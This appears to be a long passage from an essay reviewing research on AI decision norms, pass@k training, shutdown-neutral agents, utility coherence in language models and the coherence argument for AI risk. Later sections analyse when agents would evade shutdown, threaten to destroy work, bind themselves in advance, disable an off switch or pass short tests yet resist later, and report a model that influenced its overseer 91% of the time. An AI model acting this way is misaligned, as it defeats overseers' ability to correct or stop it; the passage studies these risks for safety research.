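In the paper's experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning did not produce the mixture. Small networks trained to repeat their own rewarded actions moved toward always taking the action rewarded more often. A network trained to predict which action would be rewarded came close to matching the reward frequencies, as long as it kept training on its whole history. The paper leaves open whether language models behave in either way. Growth-based selection would matter only if developers or customers expanded and discarded whole model families according to shared successes and failures, rather than just training one model on its average reward.

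### Training for one success in several tries

A common way of training language models creates a similar reason to diversify. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k independent answers to a problem is correct. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) argues that this fits practical use better than scoring each answer alone, because people often ask a model several times and look for an answer that works. If each answer to a given problem is correct with probability s, then

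pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)^k.

Suppose a model has two methods and can't tell which a problem requires. Method X works on 60% of problems and method Y on the other 40%. Using X for both of two tries solves 60% of problems. If the model instead picks X with probability 0.6 on each try, it solves

0.6 × (1 − 0.4²) + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6²) = 76%.

That is the best mixture for two independent tries. With more tries, the best mixture moves toward an even split:

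| Tries | Best probability of using X | Problems solved in k tries | Success of a single try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 76% | 52% |
| 4 | 53% | 94% | 51% |
| 8 | 51% | 99.6% | 50% |

As with the lineage, mixing helps because the same uncertainty affects every try. If X instead worked on each try independently with probability 0.6, using it twice would succeed 84% of the time, and mixing in a method that works less often would lower that rate. Mixing also helps only when the model can't see how its other tries went. A model that could see its first try fail would switch methods and solve every problem within two tries.

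Gradient training can find these mixtures because it can score several answers together. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) divides the sampled answers to a problem into groups of k and gives each group one reward. It then compares each group's reward with the average across groups, as GRPO does for individual answers, and computes an adjustment for each answer. With two tries, an answer improves the group's result only if it is correct and the other answer is wrong. When the model uses X 60% of the time, an extra answer by X does this with probability 0.6 × 0.4, and an extra answer by Y with probability 0.4 × 0.6. These probabilities are equal, so training does not push the mixture toward either one.

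*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) extends the idea to graded scores by maximizing the expected best score in a set of answers. It reports that this keeps the model's output varied and solves more problems. As long as the variety helps to solve problems, this could counteract training's tendency to concentrate on one strategy, and so preserve several ways of choosing in the same model.

Training a model to succeed at least once in several tries can also reduce its success on a single try, for a reason unrelated to mixing methods. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that the pass@k gradient gives more weight to problems the model usually fails. The weight is k(1 − s)^(k − 1), where k is the number of tries and s is the success rate on a single try. With four tries, a problem with a 10% success rate gets 729 times the weight of a problem with a 90% success rate. Suppose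 a training step raises success on the hard problem from 10% to 11% and lowers it on the easy one from 90% to 85%. Average success on a single try falls by 2 percentage points, while the average chance of at least one success in four tries rises by about 1.4 points.

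## What trained agents and language models have been found to do

Scoring several answers together can teach a model to vary its methods, because variety helps solve problems. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) rewarded variety directly. They wanted to train agents to have incomplete preferences, specifically to have no preference between an early shutdown and a late one.

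### Agents trained to be neutral about shutdown

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. An agent moves around a small grid and collects coins until it shuts down. One square holds a button that delays the shutdown, which can give the agent time to reach a more valuable coin. In the paper's main example, agents trained with an ordinary reward for coins learn to press the button almost every time.

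Thornley and colleagues count an agent as preferring one option to another if it would always choose the first, and as lacking a preference if it would choose between them at random. They want an agent that picks its shutdown time at random, but then always collects the best coins it can in that time.

To train one, they have the agent play many rounds in the same grid. In round i, a coin of value c earns a reward of

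λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here m is the most the agent could collect with the shutdown time it chose, k is the number of possible shutdown times, a is the number of earlier rounds in which it chose that time, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Dividing by m makes the best early round worth as much as the best late round. The power of λ lowers the reward for a shutdown time the agent has chosen too often and raises it for one it has chosen too rarely.

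Suppose there are two shutdown times, λ is 0.9, and the agent always collects the best coins. Over 32 rounds, it earns 15.9 if it always picks the same shutdown time and 32.7 on average if it picks at random. But an agent that remembered earlier rounds could earn 36.9 without randomizing, by choosing the early shutdown 16 times and then the late one 16 times. Randomizing is therefore best only if the agent can't remember its earlier choices or tell the rounds apart. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy is then to give each shutdown time the same probability and collect the best coins each time. Like the absent-minded driver, the agent gains by randomizing because it can't distinguish its current situation from earlier ones.

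They score agents on two measures. *Usefulness* is the average share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the shutdown time it chose. *Neutrality* is how evenly the agent chooses between shutdown times. With two possible times, neutrality runs from 0 (always choosing the same one) to 1 (an even split). In the main grid, agents trained with the new reward averaged 0.99 for neutrality and 0.90 for usefulness, compared with 0.20 and 0.94 for agents trained with the ordinary reward.

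These agents used a lookup table and trained in one grid at a time. Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 grids, using two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 grids with new layouts. They also used the RLOO algorithm to train the language model Llama-3.2-3B on multiple-choice descriptions of similar situations.

| Score on new tasks | PPO | A2C | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
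| Usefulness, new reward | 0.74 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| Usefulness, ordinary reward | 0.67 | 0.64 | 1.0 |
| Neutrality, new reward | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Neutrality, ordinary reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The paper also gives the usefulness of A2C with the new reward as 0.742.) A neutrality of 0.75 means a split of roughly 80 to 20. Cullen and colleagues suggest that the new reward improved usefulness in the unfamiliar grids because random choices reduce overfitting. In the training grids, PPO agents scored 0.89 with the new reward and 0.95 with the other, while A2C agents did about equally well with either.

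So a reward can select for a pattern of choice that violates completeness without reducing usefulness on new tasks, as the paper measures it. The language model's pattern also looks like a preferential gap rather than a tie. In its test questions, the coin available with a late shutdown was worth between 1 and 25 more than the other coin, yet the model chose the two almost equally often. If it had been indifferent between the shutdown times and cared about coins, it would have picked the more valuable coin.

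Because of how usefulness is defined, agents that collect different amounts can get the same score. If an agent can collect a coin worth 2 before an early shutdown or a coin worth 4 before a late one, always delaying shutdown yields 4 and delaying it half the time yields 3 on average, but both policies score 1.0 for usefulness.

Cullen and colleagues also gave the language models 100 questions in which the models could influence when a human overseer shut them down. In their printed example, leaving the overseer alone gives a 90% chance of an early shutdown with 21 coins and a 10% chance of a late one with 46. Influencing the overseer gives a 25% chance of an early shutdown with 8 coins and a 75% chance of a late one with 30. This option yields more coins on average (24.5 against 23.5) but fewer at each shutdown time, so an agent with the intended preferences would never choose it. The model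 trained with the ordinary reward chose to influence the overseer 91% of the time, and the model trained with the new reward did so 47% of the time.

That is a large drop, but 47% is about what a coin toss between the two answers would give. The model had just learned to divide its choices almost evenly between two good answers. It may have become partly neutral about shutdown or simply have learned to randomize.

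The training also put no pressure on the gap. The agents were never offered a series of trades like the egg and the album, and they were rewarded for choosing at random. We therefore can't tell from these results whether a gap would survive training that rewards something else. The rules that Thornley and Petersen propose for avoiding money pumps require an agent to remember what it has turned down, whereas this training depends on the agent forgetting its earlier rounds. A direct test would be to give the trained agents a memory, offer them the trades, and continue training with the proceeds as the reward.

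### Whether language models' choices fit a utility function

Ordinary language models aren't trained on a reward designed to produce gaps. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 of them to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then fitted a model in which each outcome has an average utility plus some random variation. The fit improved as the language models got larger, and circular preferences fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. In larger models, the utility of a lottery was also closer to the expected utility of its outcomes. In open-ended questions, the largest models picked the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

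This is the most direct evidence that language models become more like expected utility maximizers as they grow. But the method can't easily detect gaps, because the models had to answer "A" or "B". If a model picks each option half the time, the method assigns both options the same utility and attributes the varying answers to noise, whereas Cullen and colleagues would say that the model lacks a preference. Improving one option, as with the egg and the dollar, would show which interpretation is right.

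In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) ran a test of this kind. They took 100 outcomes from the same list and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. Models then chose between each version and 30 other outcomes. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. On average across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the seven-version sequences met this condition.

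| Sequences without a reversal | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 80% |
| GLM-4.5 | 80% | 71% |

The largest GPT-5.4 model did worse than GPT-5.4 Mini in both modes, which is evidence against a simple link between size and coherence. Reasoning helped all the GPT-5.4 models but not GLM-4.5. The models ranked the versions correctly about 97% of the time when they compared them directly, so the failures don't come from confusion about which version is better.

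The test is strict, because one small dip in seven steps counts as a failure. For a typical sequence, a curve that never reverses still accounted for about 93% of the variation in the model's choices. A model with a gap between an outcome and its rival could also produce dips by choosing arbitrarily between them. Ajayi and colleagues observe that models usually gave the same answer on repeated trials, but they ran the trials at a setting that removes most randomness, so even an arbitrary choice could repeat.

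Andrews (2026) concludes in *Revealed Rationality* that the strength of Mazeika and colleagues' finding remains contested. Narrower tests have had mixed results. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) found that ten versions of Llama 2 and 3 generally satisfied transitivity, and that violations occurred only in versions tuned for chat or instructions. That tuning didn't target consistency, but the result shows that further training can add violations as well as remove them. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports nearly perfect completeness in most models. The weakest result was for independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that a third option not affect how an agent ranks the first two. This condition is different from the independence axiom.

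### Whether they violate independence

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested models on all four axioms of expected utility and found that models that reason before answering satisfy them more often. But their independence test is weak evidence about Allais-type preferences, because they instructed models to maximize money and so measured how well the models followed that goal. In the paper's example, both options have a 33% chance of paying $10, and otherwise the first pays $30 and the second $20. Anyone who wants more money would choose the first, including an agent that weights chances by the function g.

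In another, more informative experiment, they gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, choices between a sure sum and a gamble whose expected value was 5% to 15% higher or lower, without telling it what to maximize. With reasoning turned on, the model switched to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected value exceeded the sure sum. An agent with the function g and utility proportional to money would have refused every gamble. The model's fitted probability weights were also close to the actual probabilities, so any common ratio effect should be small.

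Qwen3 strongly preferred gambles with known even odds to gambles with unknown odds, a pattern that can violate the sure-thing principle. But an agent that treats unknown odds as even would be indifferent between these gambles, and might always choose the one with known odds. A stronger test would make the gamble with unknown odds slightly better.

Tak and colleagues also found that the prompt affects a model's choices. When they told the model to act afraid, it almost never gambled, and the weights fitted to its choices became very low even for likely prizes. A model that follows expected value with a neutral prompt may therefore violate independence with a different one. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that reasoning models were generally more consistent in risky choices than conversational ones. Leading conversational models behaved more like people when they had to infer the odds from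 a small sample, while leading reasoning models changed less.

Researchers have also given Allais-type lotteries to older models such as GPT-4o. These tests can reveal violations of independence, but they involve one choice at a time, so they can't show how a model would handle a conflict between its earlier and later preferences.

### Plans and money pumps

Experiments on delay come closer to this conflict. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and larger sums up to five years later. GPT-4o's answers closely fitted hyperbolic discounting, which can make a naive chooser abandon its plans. But the experiment asked only about the present and didn't check later whether the model would reverse its choice, so a resolute chooser could have given the same answers. The main analysis also excluded models whose answers didn't form a consistent curve. *Temporal Preference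 Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) found extreme and inconsistent bias toward the present in Qwen3 models, and no stable time preferences. If a model's preferences depend on the wording of the question, a reversal between two steps may have nothing to do with its dynamic choice norm.

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) studied how language models made repeated choices in three games where private and shared interests conflict. Preferences measured with standard questionnaires did not consistently predict how the models played, but preferences inferred from one game helped predict play in the others. The researchers' model of choice gives a player some probability, at each decision, of considering only the next step. It predicted new choices better than a model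 that assumed optimal planning.

This approach can detect whether a language model looks ahead, but not whether it is resolute or sophisticated. It assumes expected utility and a constant discount factor, so the norms recommend the same choices. It also allows for short-sighted choices later but values each action as if the player will choose optimally from then on, which treats every player as naive about its own lapses.

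Evidence of money pumps is limited. Andrews reports that Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) constructed money pumps from language models' circular preferences. But Gustafsson counts a money pump against an agent only if the agent knows every offer beforehand, and a model that knew the later offers might refuse a swap it would accept in isolation.

Inconsistent beliefs are easier to measure. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for probabilities of various stock returns, with each question in a separate session. They calculated the profit that someone could guarantee by betting at those probabilities. One model gave a small fall a 40% chance, a small rise a 38.33% chance, and a return in either range an 81.67% chance. The first two add to 78.33%, so a bettor could buy both bets, sell the combined one, and profit whatever happened.

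The guaranteed profit from betting against a model averaged 0.2% of the amount staked for the most consistent model and 20% for the least consistent. The models' average squared forecasting error differed by only about 10% from best to worst. More consistent models tended to be more accurate, but training that rewards accuracy alone may only weakly discourage these inconsistencies. This fits Bales's doubt that general pressure toward capability would remove all exploitable behavior.

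*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) considers a series of contracts offered over time, each of which the predictor regards as fair at the time. The predictor can face a sure loss if its current probabilities differ from the average of its probabilities after updating. The largest sure loss, as a share of initial wealth, is D/(1 + D), where D is the distance between the two sets of probabilities. If a predictor gives an event a 50% chance now but will give it 60% on average after the next observation, D is 0.1 and the loss can reach about 9%. An updating expected utility maximizer must avoid this inconsistency, but avoiding it doesn't determine which dynamic choice norm an agent follows.

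### A test that would separate resolute from sophisticated choice

None of these experiments distinguishes resolute from sophisticated behavior, but the choice between A (the sure $1 million) and B (the 1/2 chance of $3 million) could. The experimenter would present the five situations below in separate sessions. In the third and fourth, the agent would know the whole tree in advance, including any offers. The expected utility maximizer in the table values the prizes at 1 and 2.8, and the other four agents use the function g.

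| Situation | Expected utility maximizer | Naive chooser | Sophisticated planner | Resolute chooser | Machina's agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B, with no earlier risk | B | A | A | A | A |
| A single choice between a 2/3 chance of A and a 2/3 chance of B | B | B | B | B | B |
| A or B, after a 1/3 risk of nothing | B | A | A | B | B |
| The same, with an early offer to bind the agent to B for a small fee | Declines, takes B | Declines, takes A | Pays | Declines, takes B | Declines, takes B |
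| A or B, revealed only after the risk | B | A | A | A | B |

The first two situations screen the agents, because only an agent that takes A in the first and B in the second has the conflict that the norms resolve differently. The third and fourth separate the resolute chooser from the sophisticated planner and the naive chooser, and the last separates the resolute chooser from Machina's agent.

Many reasoning models may fail the screening if they follow expected value as closely as Qwen3 did. The experimenter could try prompts that encourage caution, but shouldn't tell the model to stick to its plans, because the test would then measure only obedience. Imaginary money is another problem. In one of Tak and colleagues' examples, Qwen3 reasoned that it should say it was indifferent between $20 and $30 because it couldn't receive money, but then chose the $30. Points that affect the outcome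 of a task might work better.

A language model may also carry out a plan just because the plan is in its transcript. To check for this, the experimenter could insert a plan to take $900,000 when $1 million is also available. A resolute chooser wouldn't have adopted that plan, so a model that follows it is probably continuing the text. The experimenter should also vary the order of the options, since many models favor one position. With 100 sessions per situation, the standard error of each choice frequency would be at most five percentage points.

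The same test would be cleaner with a small agent trained from scratch. Researchers could train it on single choices scored by g until it passed the screening, then place it in the trees without further training. Its behavior there would show which norm, if any, it had acquired along with its preferences. They could then continue training it on the average utility of the prizes, using both direct choices and offers to bind. If the agent was a sophisticated planner, they could see whether it first stopped paying the fee or stopped preferring A. The preference would probably disappear first, because it lowers the agent's average utility far more than the fee does.

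## What each norm implies for arguments about AI risk

If experiments showed which norm a trained agent follows, they would also show how far a well-known argument about AI risk applies to it. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of that argument in a 2008 conference talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). He argues that almost any sufficiently powerful AI will come to behave as a rational economic agent. Competition between firms or species removes only the weaknesses that rivals currently exploit, but an AI that can rewrite itself will look for all its possible weaknesses and remove those it can fix without using too many resources. His example of the danger is a chess robot, which would try to stop people from turning it off because it can't win games when it is off.

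Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, extended the argument to optimization of any kind. His Arbital essay *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* argues that optimization can remove irrationality even if nobody is looking for it. Programmers will want to fix an AI that wastes money going in circles, and reinforcement learning will favor policies that avoid this waste.

The full argument has six steps:

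1. *Exploitability*: an agent that doesn't act as an expected utility maximizer will sometimes follow a dominated strategy, one that does worse than another available strategy.
2. *Selection*: training, competition and self-modification remove dominated strategies from highly capable AI.
3. *Expected utility*: highly capable AI will therefore act as an expected utility maximizer.
4. *Goal-directedness*: an expected utility maximizer steers toward particular outcomes in the world.
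5. *Convergence*: whatever those outcomes are, it usually helps to stay switched on, keep the same goals and acquire resources.
6. *Conclusion*: highly capable AI will tend to resist shutdown and seek resources, even if nobody designed it to.

Yudkowsky's own version is more cautious. Arbital allows that the argument may not apply to some mind designs, and that a training process might miss a particular kind of incoherence. It advises against any safety plan that would fail catastrophically if advanced AI turned out not to be coherent.

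### A pump that needs a naive chooser

Yudkowsky illustrates exploitability in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). In one example, which involves no risk, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange, makes three trades at inconsistent prices, and ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange. In another, an agent with the Allais preferences pays a penny to switch from one gamble to another before a coin toss and a second penny to switch back afterwards, like the naive chooser that paid to switch from A to B and back.

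Resolute choosers and Machina's agent would pay only the first penny. A sophisticated planner that knows about both offers would pay neither penny, because it foresees that it would switch back. Exploiting it takes a different scheme, such as Gustafsson's.

The essay nevertheless concludes that any agent that can't be modeled as an expected utility maximizer must be using a dominated strategy. For proof, it cites the complete class theorem, which assumes complete and transitive preferences, as Thornley notes in *There Are No Coherence Theorems*. The switch example shows only that violating independence leads to losses when combined with naive choice.

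### Utility functions that fit any behavior

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected to the later step of inferring goals from expected utility maximization. If a utility function can assign values to whole histories, including the agent's own actions, then any behavior maximizes some utility function. One such function assigns 1 to histories in which the agent always does what it would in fact have done, and 0 to all others.

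Bales applies this to an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. Its preferences look circular, but they are consistent if it wants a banana at the first moment, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third. Shah's own example is a robot that only twitches. It counts as an expected utility maximizer in this sense, but it has no goal in the ordinary sense and no reason to resist shutdown.

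The objection is logically correct. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts this, but argues that the objection misses an important connection between coherence and goals. There are at least three ways to look for such a connection.

One reply to Shah, which Grace (2021) makes in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, is that coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs an agent actually has, not those an observer could invent for it. If the agent with the apple wants fruit and money, it is three pennies worse off by its own standards.

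Another is simplicity. A utility function that rewards one random sequence of 1,000 left and right twitches takes about 1,000 bits to write down, as many as the sequence itself, and it doesn't help predict the next twitch. "Win at chess" is much shorter, and it helps predict moves in positions the robot has never seen. Bales suggests that capable AI may have fairly simple utility functions because simple functions are easier to compute with.

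The last is training. If developers score an agent by its results, a policy of twitching or running in circles will score badly, whatever utility function an observer might assign to it.

These replies make goal-directedness plausible for many trained agents, but each depends on facts about the agent's preferences, design or training, which an axiom about consistent choice can't provide. Bales adds that once we know enough about an AI's goals to make the expected utility model informative, we may learn more from that knowledge than from the model.

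### Which way the pressure points

Katja Grace's *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021) treats coherence as a force and gives conditions under which it would change an agent. The agent would have to be able to detect the inconsistency, face a realistic loss large enough to matter, be motivated by that loss to become consistent, and be able to change its own preferences. The loss might not motivate an agent with circular preferences, which might conclude that losing money is good because the loss is equivalent to a series of trades that were each good. Developers can also change an agent, but they would mainly want its preferences to match their own, so consistency might only be a side effect.

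Grace thinks that the force toward consistency exists, though its strength is unknown, and that it usually makes agents that already have some goals more goal-directed. A more consistent agent wastes less effort, just as a company with one chief executive gets further than one that keeps replacing its executives and reversing their policies. An agent that becomes more consistent will also probably resemble its earlier self. If it was indifferent to trading anywhere from 10 to 15 blue balls for a red one, it is more likely to settle on 12 than to develop an unrelated desire.

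In the example with the balls, the agent has a preferential gap because it doesn't respond to small changes in price. It can lose three blue balls by buying a red ball for 14 and selling it for 11. Settling on a single price would prevent this, but so would refusing any trade that leaves the agent with less than it had before. Thornley's and Petersen's rules make the agent refuse such trades without removing the gap.

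The same ambiguity arises for agents that violate independence. Take the naive chooser from the original decision tree, with its sure $1 million (A) and its 1/2 chance of $3 million (B). It takes A when the choice stands alone and again when the choice follows a 1/3 risk of nothing, but in a single choice it prefers a 2/3 chance of B to a 2/3 chance of A. It could become consistent by changing any one of several things:

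- If it takes B after the risk, it behaves like a resolute chooser or Machina's agent.
- If it takes the 2/3 chance of A in the single choice, it behaves like an expected utility maximizer that values $3 million at less than twice $1 million.

Each option changes one of the three choices. So even if Grace is right that agents change as little as possible, pressure to avoid losses doesn't favor expected utility over resolute choice.

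The ability to self-modify wouldn't necessarily lead an AI to maximize expected utility either. *AI prediction case study 5* objects to Omohundro that the theorem about exploitation does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become an expected utility maximizer. A sophisticated planner that could rewrite itself would have reason to become resolute instead. Bales describes a further obstacle for an AI that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing its successor. If the successor is consistent and prefers A to C, it will use resources to get A instead of C, although the first AI prefers C. The first AI therefore has a reason, by its own preferences, not to make the successor consistent.

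Bales also doubts that intelligence and consistency always increase together. Many nonhuman animals come close to satisfying the axioms that people violate, perhaps because an agent with a more detailed picture of the world has more preferences to keep consistent. He regards this as only suggestive.

### The same request to stop

We can compare the norms in a case where an AI must decide whether to accept shutdown. Suppose the AI cares only about the value of the work it produces. There is a 1/3 chance that its project fails early and produces nothing. Otherwise, the operators ask the AI to stop and hand over its unfinished work, which has a utility of 1. The AI can comply, or it can try to evade shutdown and keep working. If it evades shutdown successfully, the finished work has a utility of 2.8. If the operators catch it, they discard everything.

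If evading shutdown has an even chance of success, this choice is the same as the one between A and B. The table shows how likely success must be before each agent evades shutdown. The expected utility maximizer uses these utilities directly, and the other agents also apply the function g.

| Agent | Request comes with no earlier risk | Request comes after the 1/3 risk |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility maximizer | 36% | 36% |
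| Naive chooser, sophisticated planner | 53% | 53% |
| Resolute chooser, Machina's agent | 53% | 45% |

All of these agents evade shutdown if they are likely enough to succeed. The norm affects how likely success must be, whether that threshold depends on the agent's history, and what the agent does before the shutdown request arrives.

### Updating maximizers and their values

The updating expected utility maximizer fits the risk argument best. It already acts as the third step predicts, so the argument no longer depends on exploitability or selection. It also has the lowest threshold in the table.

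But the low threshold depends on the AI's utilities as well as its norm, so an AI with the same norm and different utilities could behave differently. If the finished work were worth 1.8 instead of 2.8, the AI would evade only when its chance of success was above 56%. If the work were still worth 2.8 but the AI disliked evading its operators enough to lower the utility of doing so by 2, it would comply even when evasion was certain to succeed, because evading would have a utility of 0.8 and complying a utility of 1.

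The scope of an AI's goals also matters. Bales considers a utility function that gives 1 for every chess game won, with no limit on when, where or how many. An AI with this goal always has a reason to survive and gather resources. An AI that only wants to win one game this afternoon has little reason to secure its survival for the next century.

The expected utility norm implies that past risks don't change an agent's choices. An evaluator who offers the agent the same options with the same odds can expect the same answer in a fresh test as in the middle of a project, but only if the agent regards the two situations as equivalent. If it suspects a test and cares about what happens after deployment, it may comply in order to be deployed. A naive chooser or sophisticated planner with such goals could do the same, so this risk isn't specific to expected utility.

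### Promises, threats and changes of plan

A resolute chooser can avoid exploitation without maximizing expected utility. Arbital acknowledges that incoherence might remain if it does an agent no harm, since there would be no reason to spend computing power on removing it. Resolute choice may be an example.

Resolute choice doesn't make the agent safe, though. If evading shutdown has a 50% chance of success, the agent complies with a shutdown request that comes without any earlier risk, but tries to evade shutdown after the 1/3 risk if that was its plan. A developer who saw only the first case would wrongly think the agent was safe.

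A resolute agent's ability to keep commitments could help or harm its operators. To separate this ability from attitudes to risk, suppose the agent judges gambles by their expected utility but keeps to the plan that was best at the outset. Its operators consider giving it an extra day, which would raise the value of its work from 1 to 1.2 but also create an opportunity to escape, worth 1.4 in expectation. An updating maximizer would take that opportunity, so operators who know this won't grant it the extra day, and it gets 1. A resolute agent can promise to stop after the extra day and will do so. If the operators can tell that it will, it gets 1.2 and they keep control.

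The same firmness makes threats credible. Suppose the agent has no way to escape but says it will destroy its work, worth 1, if the operators shut it down. If they give in, it can continue with a prospect worth 1.4. An updating maximizer wouldn't carry out the threat after they refused, because it would lose the work and gain nothing. An agent that keeps to its initial plan would. Making the threat is its best plan if the operators will give in more than 71% of the time.

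McClennen's requirement that a plan still be defensible when the agent acts on it distinguishes the promise from the threat. The agent that keeps its promise has already gained from being trustworthy, since it gets 1.2 instead of the 1 it would otherwise have had, while the agent whose threat has failed has gained nothing. An agent that was resolute only in McClennen's sense could therefore make credible promises but could not make this threat. This does not settle whether training would produce such selective resolve.

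Expected utility maximizers can make threats too. In his talk, Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the idea that an AI might deliberately start to value retribution, even when this harms the AI, and reveal the change to an opponent as a deterrent. The resolute agent differs only in that it doesn't have to change its values first.

In this example, a resolute chooser is easier to redirect partway through a plan than an expected utility maximizer, but harder to redirect than a naive chooser. When evasion has an even chance of success, the expected utility maximizer needs a bonus of 0.4 in utility to stop after the 1/3 risk, while the naive chooser needs no bonus. Machina's agent needs 0.12, and so does a resolute chooser that knew from the beginning that the operators might offer a bonus. If the offer comes as a surprise and the resolute chooser reconsiders, even a tiny bonus is enough, because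 it would stop for nothing if it were choosing afresh.

A resolute agent resists correction most when it treats unexpected instructions as distractions from its plan. Whether it does so depends on how it identifies situations the plan doesn't cover, which the definition of resolute choice doesn't specify. New information needn't be a problem, because a good plan specifies how to respond to it, but replacing the agent's goals might be. An updating maximizer acts on new goals at its next choice, but a resolute agent could continue with a plan it made for its old goals if the plan is stored somewhere the change doesn't affect, such as its transcript. Both kinds of agent may also try to prevent the change if they expect it.

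### Planners that act before the request

A seller of commitments can exploit a sophisticated planner, so the first step of the risk argument applies to this planner. The selection step is weaker, because the planner loses only a small fee, and only when someone offers the right kind of commitment.

At the 50% odds, this planner complies whenever the operators ask it to stop. Before the early risk, however, it prefers a plan of evading them, so it has the same reason to bind itself as in the original tree. It might start a separate program to continue the work, or give up its ability to stop. Omohundro expects that an AI prevented from changing its code might build other agents to get around the restriction, and a sophisticated planner could use such agents to bind itself.

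An evaluation that begins with the shutdown request would therefore miss the dangerous act. Evaluators would have to start before the early risk, offer the agent a way to make its later choice irreversible, and observe whether it accepts. They would also need a control condition with the same offer but no early risk. The planner with the function g has no reason to bind itself in the control condition, whereas an agent that simply likes to secure its future might bind itself in both.

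Whether self-binding is dangerous depends on the agent's preferences, which determine what it tries to lock in. The norm explains only why the agent acts early. For example, a planner that initially wanted to comply but expected to be tempted later would have reason to bind itself to comply.

If evaluators asked a naive chooser at the start what it would do, it could sincerely report a plan to evade shutdown and then comply when the request came. It could also do the reverse, so its stated plans are poor evidence of its later behavior.

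### Tests that leave out the past

Machina's agent avoids the usual money pumps without maximizing expected utility, so the argument from exploitability fails for it as well. For safety, the norm matters mainly for evaluation, because the agent's response to a shutdown request can depend on risks it faced earlier. If it has even odds of evading shutdown, it complies only if its initial chance of reaching the request was above 8/9. A short test with no earlier risk meets this condition, but a long project may not, so an agent that complies in the test may still resist shutdown in the project.

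Suppose each stage of a project has a 2% risk of failing completely. The agent complies after five stages, which the project had a 90.4% chance of surviving, but evades after six, when that chance was 88.6%. Its behavior changes even though it hid nothing during the short test and its preferences over whole prospects are the same. Evaluators can find the difference by keeping the final options fixed and varying only the record of earlier risks. Erasing that record in deployment would make the agent comply again, but might also make it worse at its job.

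This danger depends on what the agent would have received if the project had failed. If an early failure would have left it with partial credit worth 0.5 instead of nothing, the agent that follows Buchak's rule complies after the 1/3 risk. A long record of risks can therefore raise or lower the agent's willingness to accept shutdown, so history dependence makes simple tests unreliable without making the agent more dangerous in general.

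### A gap is not enough to ensure shutdown

Incomplete preferences bear more directly on shutdown. If an agent has no preference between an early and a late shutdown, it seems to have no reason to resist the early one. It can also avoid money pumps by remembering the options it has turned down, so the risk of exploitation doesn't force it to complete its preferences.

However, lacking a preference doesn't by itself guarantee that the agent will leave the off switch alone. Suppose it collects 20 coins whether shutdown comes early or late. If it doesn't interfere, shutdown comes early with a probability of 90%. It can pay 1 coin to reduce this to 10%. One of its utility functions counts coins and adds 10 for an early shutdown, while the other counts coins and adds 10 for a late one:

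| Option | Function that favors early shutdown | Function that favors late shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Don't interfere | 29 | 21 |
| Pay 1 coin to interfere | 20 | 28 |

The functions rank the two options differently, so the agent has a gap between them as well. It may interfere, even though doing so costs a coin no matter when shutdown comes. To rule this out, the agent needs another principle, such as comparing the options separately for each shutdown time. It would then see that 20 coins beat 19 whether shutdown comes early or late, so it wouldn't pay a coin to interfere.

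Even that principle doesn't help if interfering has no downside for the agent. The agent then has no reason either to interfere or to refrain. Developers could give interference a downside, train the agent to leave the switch alone when nothing else is at stake, or do both.

Arbital says developers might build a deliberately incoherent agent if that helped with safety, but expects this to be difficult because they would have to resist pressure toward coherence from training and any such pressure from the agent itself. An agent with a stable gap has no preference for closing it, which reduces the pressure from the agent, but the shutdown experiments don't settle whether developers could resist the pressure from training.

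### Whether the subgoals need expected utility

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) bases its case for convergent subgoals on the observation that most goals require physical and computational resources, and that more resources usually allow better results. It concludes that a system that maximizes expected utility will develop subgoals related to resources. The argument depends mainly on the observation about resources, and an assumption about choice weaker than expected utility maximization is enough to complete it.

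Suppose the chess robot has a 60% chance of winning if its off switch works and a 90% chance if it disables the switch, and disabling it has no downside. With a win worth 1, disabling the switch raises the robot's expected utility from 0.6 to 0.9. Under the function g, the value rises from 0.43 to 0.82. A naive chooser, a sophisticated planner, a resolute chooser and Machina's agent would all disable the switch, because each prefers a higher chance of winning to a lower one. They only need to be able to compare these two prospects, so they would make this choice even if they violated independence.

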